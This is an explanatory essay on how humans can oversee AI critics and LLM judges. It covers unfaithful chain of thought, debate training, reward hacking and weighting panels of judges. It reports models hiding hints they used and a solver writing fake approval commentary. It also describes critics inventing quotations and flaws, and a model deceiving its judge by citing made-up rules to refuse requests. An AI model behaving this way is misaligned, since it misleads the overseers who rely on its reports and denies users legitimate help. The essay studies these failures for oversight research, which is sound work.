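As Marchal and colleagues warned, a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out, can be a justification invented for an answer the model already had. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint to the question, such as a statement that the answer was C. The models usually chose the hinted answer and gave reasons for it. They almost never mentioned the hint, even though they would often have answered differently without it.

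In one case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because this led to 4. Its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation.

A correct verdict can also come with flawed written reasoning, because models sometimes write down a mistaken step and silently correct it. A careful reader who finds the mistake would then reject that correct verdict.

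*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, on some tasks, a simple statistical tool could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing that activity in the direction the tool had identified changed the answer much more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that LLM judges, too, often rationalised their decisions in their explanations when researchers changed the labels attached to summaries. This study covered only summaries and gave no margins of error.

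A rationale written after the verdict can still be sound. Mathematicians often guess a result before they prove it, and this doesn't make the proof less valid. An overseer who can check the premises and the logic has what Goldman calls direct justification, however the critic reached its verdict. But she can't assume the rationale shows how the critic thinks, so a sensible rationale is weaker evidence that the critic's later verdicts will be right.

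### Good legal reasoning without better predictions

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how well a model reasoned with whether its verdict was right. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason about each case and predict whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students rated how comprehensively the model had carried out each step of the legal test. The students could compare the model's reasoning with the court's own, which an overseer wouldn't have.

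Across 60 rated responses, the correlation between these ratings and correct predictions was only 0.08. Responses with the right prediction averaged 4.27 out of 5, and those with the wrong one averaged 4.20. An expert's step-by-step instructions raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45, but the number of correct predictions fell from 18 to 17 out of 22 cases.

This is weak evidence that reasons and accuracy are unrelated. Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 17 cases, so the model's predictions may have had little to do with its legal analysis. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Even if the 60 responses were independent, they would be compatible with any correlation from about −0.2 to 0.3, which includes the 0.19 that Karvetski and colleagues found between their composite and the accuracy of single forecasts.

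But an overseer could not have used the ratings to decide which predictions to trust. She could not have got reliable ratings from other models either. The three LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The written analysis also left out most of the model's work, because GPT-5.4 does much of its reasoning in text that its developer doesn't release.

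### Faults that take longer to find than to write

Some false statements take much longer to check than to make. A critic can write in a second that no other part of a large program uses a certain function, but an overseer might need an hour to check this. If a rationale contains twenty such claims, one of them false, and the overseer has time to check five at random, she has only a 25% chance of finding the false one.

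Debate researchers worry about an extreme version called an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a mistake that even a capable opponent can't locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but have nothing specific to show the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) mentions a debate procedure that other researchers designed to reduce this problem.

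An argument can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), raters labeled the tactics that people and models used to persuade others. They agreed least about which statements were misleading, meaning technically true but likely to lead the listener to a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that such statements may be especially hard to spot. But only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement and no false one, so someone checking the facts would usually have had a false statement to find.

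Omissions are a common way to mislead with the truth. Suppose a system refuses a request for two reasons and its explanation mentions one. The explanation is true, but someone who fixes that one problem will get a second refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice this kind of failure. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations at least 4 out of 5. These ratings only weakly distinguished explanations that would work from those that wouldn't (AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62).

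It worked much better to ask whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking what would follow from a critique than by asking whether it is correct. She would still need some cases with known answers to find out which judges can answer this kind of question well.

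### When sound arguments win

People can be very good at recognising a sound argument. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say there is no way to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

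After answering, participants read one argument that another participant had written for the opposite answer. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right one, and 62 of those could explain why. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem gave up the right answer. People who had been very confident in the wrong answer were about as likely to change their minds as the rest.

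The researchers also checked whether people were following the logic rather than the wording. They changed the question so that there was no way to tell the answer, then showed new participants the same arguments. The argument for "yes" no longer worked, and it persuaded only one of 26 people. With the original question, the same pair of arguments had persuaded 21 of 50.

More than half of those who started out wrong still ignored a short, correct argument. Discussion was more effective. When students worked on the problem in groups, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 of the groups analysed in which someone had already solved it, the group adopted that answer, even though in four of them someone with a wrong answer was the most confident. (The researchers left out one group that rejected the right answer because a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

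Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers. For problems like these, an overseer who ignored the reasons and counted votes would often accept the majority's wrong answer.

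These groups differ from AI debates in their goals. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when people disagree but share the same goal. A debater's goal is to win, and training a critic to persuade can make this problem worse.

There is some evidence that AI debaters argue more persuasively for what they believe. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues identified which side four models favoured on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had them debate both sides. All four were more persuasive when they defended the side they favoured. Yet when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the less persuasive side received the higher quality ratings.

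The results are weak evidence that honesty wins debates. The questions had no right answers, and the judge, a language model, chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. It may have chosen that side because it shared the debaters' opinions.

### Which tasks let readers recognise a sound argument?

Trouche and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain when the right answer wins. The person who has it needs the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it, and the listeners must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Short problems in logic and arithmetic meet these conditions for most adults. An objection to a program also meets them if it includes an input on which the program fails, because the overseer can run the program on that input.

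The conditions can fail even when the subject looks simple. In one of the problems for ten-year-olds, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than it sold for feels like a loss. In 13 groups, at least one child had the right answer, but only eight of those groups adopted it. The children who were right could do the sum but probably couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer. A good critique may therefore need to explain why the tempting answer is wrong as well as why the correct one is right.

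Discussion can even do harm when nobody has the necessary concepts. The same researchers describe an experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. The arguments for the wrong answer may have been more sensible, given what the children knew.

Readers are less able to check an argument when the question requires weighing considerations, such as whether a restriction on speech was proportionate or a suspect's motive was strong enough. They can follow every sentence and still have no step to test. Language models may have the same difficulty. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) cites evidence that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones.

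## What happens when a critic is rewarded for convincing the judge?

In most of the debates described so far, nobody had trained the critic to win. Developers can do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If an overseer gives more weight to convincing critiques and developers train critics on her decisions, the critics will learn to write whatever convinces her. She may learn something about an untrained critic from its confident wording, but she learns much less when the critic has practiced convincing her over thousands of rounds of training.

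Suppose a critic reviews changes to the online shop's code. Developers could reward it for convincing the judge that there is a bug, for giving the right verdict, or for naming a bug that really exists. The table shows how these rewards differ, with 1 for a reward and 0 for none.

| What happens | Convincing the judge | Right verdict | Real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reports a real double charge and the judge believes it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
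| Critic reports a real double charge and the judge dismisses it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic misses the double charge but invents a database error, which the judge believes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critic invents an error in correct code and the judge believes it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers can reward a critic for persuasion using only a judge, even on questions that nobody can answer. Rewarding it for correct verdicts requires ground truth, as a track record does. Rewarding it for finding real flaws requires someone or something that can check each flaw it reports.

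### Early critic models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, without rewarding the models for persuasion. Labelers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than labelers without help.

Some of those extra flaws could have been bad criticisms that the labelers accepted too easily. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the models' help and 27% without it. The people who wrote these summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so the help didn't noticeably lower the quality of the critiques.

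The models seemed better at detecting flawed answers than at describing the flaws. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models. A critic's verdict may therefore deserve more trust than its reasons suggest.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic using human rankings. Contractors ranked critiques of computer code, and a second model was trained to predict their rankings. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to score well with that second model. This rewards a critic for impressing human raters. As a precaution, for most of the training data, the contractors first inserted bugs into the code and wrote down what they had done, so they knew of at least one real bug when they compared the critiques. On code without inserted bugs, the raters agreed with one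 another less, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid contractors did, even though the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per review. It also invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching bugs and inventing them by generating 28 candidates for each critique and rewarding or penalizing length when choosing among them, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training other models. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

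### A solver and a critic trained together

Raters won't always know where the bugs are. Rewarding a critic for persuasion might be safer if it faces an opponent, since a misleading argument will earn little if the opponent exposes it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported encouraging results on reading questions with two possible answers, where the researchers assigned each debater a side.

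*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was left unchanged and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so a weaker system was then supervising a stronger one.

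In the basic version, the model wrote a solution as the *solver*. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote an objection to the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Neither version used the true answers for training. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, to show how much it could learn from perfect feedback.

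The solver's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points (about 45%) lost by relying on the weaker judge.

The critic made a more important difference after the solver's accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Kenton and colleagues used this decline to measure reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two extra points at the peak because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

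The solver without a critic learned to write fake commentary in its solutions, as if the judge or an opponent had already approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions was to a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time and in order, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The right answer is 704, but the solver counted 128 by assuming that letter 9 would always come next. The secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. The solver also wrote that the opponent could find no flaws and called the problem an "easy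 win". The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer.

The critic sometimes gave the judge much better evidence. In another problem, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed that a certain boundary value was possible. The critic pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that an equation which needed three positive solutions had only one real solution at that value. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed this and rejected the answer.

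The two-point gain is less certain than it looks, because it comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debating models at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may therefore explain part of the delay in the judge's decline, but probably not all of it, since preliminary debates with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic.

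### What did the critic learn?

When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in preliminary runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Kenton and colleagues therefore had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. A word limit prevents this problem, but may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

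Even with the limit, the critic used other tactics to persuade the judge. In most runs its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely confirmed any, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. It found real gaps in some solutions, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as a problem not specifying real or complex numbers. It used bold type and capital letters and called errors catastrophic.

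The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing, routinely inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver was allowed to reply, the weakened judge stayed accurate for longer, and the solver did nearly as well as it had with the normal judge and no reply. But the solver's replies also included capital letters and accusations against the critic, so the extra round didn't make either side argue more honestly.

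Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic can still serve its purpose, and compare it to a defence attorney who must make the strongest case regardless of the truth. The developers keep only the solver's first answer once training ends, so the critiques matter only for their effect on that answer. One result supports their argument. When the researchers instructed both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge performed worse, but the solver still learned to answer about as accurately as under normal instructions.

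This defence works for a developer who wants a better solver, but not for an overseer who wants critiques she can rely on. If a critic objects to correct and incorrect solutions equally often, she learns nothing from the fact that it objected. She can learn only from the content of the objection, and only if she can check it. The same training can therefore produce a more accurate solver and a critic whose verdicts are nearly useless.

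Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a more worrying result. Their solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were right, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a version where the critic gave a second speech at the end, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and then condemn it when the solver could no longer reply.

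Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team used easier problems, which its model could already mostly solve, and handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). Kenton's team used harder problems, more capable models and strict word limits on critiques. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which protected the judge. The results are also more alike than they first appear, because the DeepMind critic took over too until the researchers restricted it. In both experiments the solver improved despite the critic's bad behavior.

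### Finding the right answer or convincing the judge of it

The critic in these debates earned its reward by getting solutions rejected. Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to comparing the two weighting rules. They stopped training the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers, with one of two rewards:

- In the *classifying* version, the critic said whether a solution was correct, and earned its reward if it was right.
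- In the *convincing* version, the critic earned its reward when the judge reached the right verdict after reading the critique.

In the convincing version, the critic had to support the solver when the solver was right and oppose it when it was wrong. A critic that talked the judge out of a correct answer would get a lower reward, so this version didn't reward lies in the way the debates did.

The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, including on unseen problems, but it learned to convince the judge much more slowly. That slowness therefore can't have come only from a lack of mathematical ability. As in the earlier work on summaries, recognising a bad answer and getting someone else to recognise it were different skills.

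It is tempting to conclude that developers should reward critics for accuracy instead of persuasion, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers warn that the two rewards aren't directly comparable. Suppose the judge follows the critic 20% of the time and otherwise relies on its own view, which is right 75% of the time. If the critic's verdicts improve from 70% right to 90%, its classifying reward rises by 20 points. Its convincing reward rises only from 0.74 to 0.78:

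0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.74

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.78

A curve could therefore rise slowly more because the judge is stubborn than because the critic learns slowly. The researchers suggest stubbornness as one possible cause and random variation in the judge's votes as another, but they didn't investigate further. They also didn't study what the critics wrote. Nobody knows whether the classifying critic gave better reasons than the convincing one, or whether seeing the classifying critic's verdicts would have helped the judge.

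Both versions also relied on the true answers. If an overseer has enough true answers to train a critic, the experiment gives her a reason to consider relying on the critic's track record and using its verdicts directly, instead of asking it to persuade a weaker judge.

### Training against a judge with no opponent

Other studies have trained a model against a judge without a critic. Wen and others had already found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to produce more answers like those it had accepted. Zhou hid the correct answers from the model and used them only to measure the results.

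After two rounds of training, the judge approved 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, but the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The model had made its wrong answers more convincing without making fewer of them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept the rest of the method the same, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's approval wasn't inflated.

Accuracy was this low by design. Zhou used an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to approve. If a is the share of answers that are correct, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of right answers it rejects, then

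approval rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × F − a × M

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. This kind of reward hacking is most dangerous on tasks where the model is often wrong, where an overseer also most needs a reliable judge.

Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging worked well on these problems. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the instructions merely told it to recompute the answer. If the judge's own answer really is independent, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed the rate at which it gets those problems wrong. This guarantee is strong when the judge can solve nearly all the problems,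 but weak when an overseer has asked for critics because she couldn't solve them.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to fool. The requests they used had no single right answer, so they treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning, and then used these judges to train other models.

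Models trained against the direct judges soon earned almost perfect scores from them, while their scores from the gold-standard model fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges also earned high scores from the gold-standard model. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-studied model had learned to deceive the gold-standard model as well, by citing invented rules to refuse requests and then praising its own refusal.

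The deception even worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small Llama model scored 89.6%, just below the 92.4% of o3, a much stronger OpenAI model. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn about the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The judges' track records did little to predict these results. On a fixed set of test cases, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet training with the two judges led to opposite results, as measured by the gold standard. Test cases written before training can't show how a judge will respond to outputs that a model has learned to write specifically for it.

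### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding critics for right verdicts avoids the problem of persuasion, but a critic can then reach the right verdict by a shortcut and attach unrelated reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a length limit of 100. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first broke the limit and never mentioned the product. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, made the same choice. The o3 model had found both faults. The smaller o3-mini preferred the second response because it used emoji and had a heading stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters, a claim the model hadn't checked.

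Such mismatches are common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones on the task of choosing the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34% and a small Qwen-based judge 44%. In the same paper, models solving mathematics problems very rarely reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The difference is probably because a judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing, while a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

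Rewarding a critic only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the human experts' reasons also appeared in a model's critique. That share fell from 25.1% to 21.1% after the model was trained this way. The model stopped citing specific evidence and made vague remarks instead. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

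They then multiplied the reward for the right verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so a critic had to do well on both to get a high reward. The share of reasons matched rose to 37.2%. The verdicts improved too. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger of two trained models was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% when the researchers rewarded only verdicts. Even developers who care only about accuracy may therefore want to reward good reasons during training.

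Rewarding the reasons alone failed, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. The method also requires people to write out their reasons for thousands of training examples. It rewards agreement with human experts, which isn't quite the same as soundness, so a critic would get no reward for finding a real fault the experts had missed.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a method that doesn't depend on matching a list. They trained a *verifier*, a critic that reads a mathematical proof, reports any flaws and gives a score of 0 for a fundamentally flawed proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 1 for a complete one. At first they rewarded it for following the required format and for coming close to the score that human experts had given. If the experts' score was s and the verifier's was s′, the second part of the reward was

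R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could invent a flaw, give a score of 0 and receive the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Human experts had rated examples of the verifier's analyses to provide its training data. The new reward was

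R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the verifier follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. A verifier that gave the right score but invented a flaw used to earn 1 × 1 = 1. If the meta-verifier detects the invented flaw and rates the analysis 0, the verifier now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. A track record based on scores would have shown no difference between the old and new verifiers, although the new one gave better reasons. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the training reward. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the verifier learning to get higher ratings without giving better reasons.

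There is some outside evidence that the approach works. Shao and colleagues later used it to label new proofs automatically. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and counted a reported flaw only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. This replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in the researchers' quality checks. Experts confirmed that the final system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though this doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

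They used a similar reward to make the system admit its own mistakes. Without it, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The quality of the proof counted for 76% of the reward and an accurate self-assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof, said so and accurately explained why would earn 0.24, but it would earn nothing if it called the same proof perfect. The DeepMind critic had no such incentive, since it lost reward whenever it helped the judge recognise a correct solution.

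Meta-verification relies on reported flaws usually being easier to confirm than to find. This is less clearly true when the flaw is a matter of judgment, such as an essay being superficial or a plan being too risky. In those cases the meta-verifier would also be judging by what sounds right, and a critic trained against it for long enough might learn to invent flaws that it accepts.

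## Does weighting by accuracy improve a panel of LLM judges?

Training a better critic takes a lot of data and access to the model. An overseer with neither can still ask several existing models to judge the same work and combine their verdicts. She can weight every judge equally, give each a fixed weight based on its track record, or adjust the weights for each piece of work according to which judges are likely to be right about it.

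Fixed weights can do very little on a small panel. When three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, either one judge outweighs the other two combined and decides every case, or any two judges can outvote the third, as in a simple majority vote. For example, weights of 2.2, 0.8 and 0.8 let the first judge decide every case, while weights of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 give the same results as equal weights. Exact weights matter more on larger panels, or when judges give scores on a scale, because every change in a weight then moves the average.

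### Choosing judges for each case

One reason to vary the weights is that the best judge for one job may be poor at another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest of ten LLM judges at deciding whether a source supported a summary, but one of the weakest at deciding whether the summary had left anything out. Their system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, tries to predict such differences for each text:

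1. It measures features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic.
2. For each judge, a small statistical model uses these features to predict the probability that the judge's score will be close to a human expert's.
3. The system keeps the K judges with the highest predicted probabilities. The researchers choose K in advance by testing different values on separate data.
4. It averages the scores of those judges, weighting each by its predicted probability.

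Suppose K is 3, the chosen judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and they score an answer 3, 2 and 1 out of 3. Their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the answer gets 2.2 instead of the 2.0 a simple average would give. The first judge gets only 1.5 times the weight of the second, whereas the log-odds formula would give a judge that is right 90% of the time over five times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. Choosing the judges may therefore matter more than weighting them, but the main comparisons don't separate the two effects.

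Li and colleagues compared each method's scores with human experts' scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. In deciding whether retrieved documents supported an answer, Jury-on-Demand reached 0.68, the best single judge 0.63, and a simple average of all ten judges 0.58. Fixed weights fitted to the experts' scores by regression came close to Jury-on-Demand, at 0.65.

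Fixed weights did much worse when the task was to decide whether an answer was complete. The table shows the results for three sets of questions.

| Method | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and Reddit | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Best single judge | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Simple average | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Regression weights | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Weights from past correlation with experts | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

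The best single judge was a different model in each column, so an overseer would have needed to know which one to pick. On the research papers, the system's lead over the best single judge was far smaller than the variation between runs.

Surprisingly, weights based on past performance did worse than equal weights. Li and colleagues converted each judge's past correlation into a weight with the softmax function, which in its usual form gives a judge with a correlation of 0.4 only about 22% more weight than one with 0.2. Such a small adjustment shouldn't have hurt the panel's performance so much. The result is a reason not to assume that any sensible-looking accuracy weights will help, but it is weak evidence that accuracy weighting itself is harmful.

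The system's choices seem to reflect real differences between judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as the others on short answers but often gave long, unsupported answers the top score, and the system chose it less often for long answers. But the system could also do well by choosing harsh judges for short answers, even if those judges were no better at evaluating them. Li and colleagues made most of their incomplete answers by deleting sentences from complete ones, so short answers were more likely to deserve low scores.

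An overseer would also need many expert scores to train the predictors. When Li and colleagues tested the system on subjects left out of the training data, only some of what it had learned carried over.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If nobody has scored the judges, an overseer can sometimes estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Two good judges should agree often because both are usually right, while a judge who guesses will agree with any other judge about half the time.

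Suppose two judges make independent mistakes and are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, whichever answer is true. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. The equation then becomes 2a₁₂ − 1 = s₁ × s₂. Two judges aren't enough to find both unknowns, but three judges give three pairs and three equations. If c stands for 2a − 1, the solution for the first judge is

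s₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃)

For example, suppose that over thousands of cases judge A agrees with B 66% of the time and with C equally often, while B and C agree 58% of the time. The values of c are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. A therefore has s = √(0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 0.16) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives B and C 70% each. The overseer can work out all three accuracies without knowing any of the right answers, but she has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

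The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard version of this idea in 1979. Their model gives each judge a separate error rate for each possible true answer. A common way to fit it is to start with the majority verdicts as provisional answers, score each judge against them, use those scores to reweight the votes, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used a related method in a system called Weaver. A language model wrote many answers to each question, and 33 LLM judges and other scoring models helped pick one. The success rates of these verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. When the researchers learned the weights from the correct answers to every question, the weighted panel beat a simple average by 7.8% on average, and by as much as 11.2 points.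 These gains are an upper limit that an overseer could not achieve, because the researchers tested the panel on the same correct answers. With only 1% of the correct answers, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

Weaver needs fewer labels. It turns every score into a yes or no, drops verifiers that seem uninformative, and solves a set of agreement equations like the ones above. It typically uses five to ten labeled questions to estimate how often the model's answers are right. With answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver picked a correct one 87.7% of the time on average. The stronger model o3-mini averaged 86.7% when answering the questions itself.

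Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver beat an unweighted average by 17.1%. Some of that gain probably comes from dropping bad verifiers, and even a short track record can help an overseer do that. Still, the result is good evidence that equal weights are a poor choice when a panel includes some very weak members.

### When judges share mistakes

The agreement method fails badly if the judges' errors aren't independent. Suppose B and C are copies of one model and always give the same verdict. Each is still right 70% of the time, and A still agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The formula would then estimate an accuracy of 100% for B and C, but 66% for A, the best judge. Even if B and C agreed on only 90% of cases, the formula would still rate them at about 95% and A at 68%.

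A track record based on ground truth would correct these estimates, but it wouldn't be enough to weight the votes correctly. Suppose A, the 90% judge, reports a bug while B and C see none. If the judges make mistakes independently, A is right with probability 0.62, as in the earlier example. If B and C are copies, C's verdict adds nothing to B's. The odds in A's favour are then 9 ÷ (7/3), or about 3.9 to 1, and A is right with probability 0.79. The individual records are the same in both cases, so an overseer also needs to know how often the judges are wrong together to tell which probability to use.

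A formula from survey statistics, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) applies to LLM panels, converts this into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges count as ten if their correlation is 0 and as one if it is 1. At a correlation of ρ, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the overseer adds. The formula describes how much averaging reduces error, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a vote.

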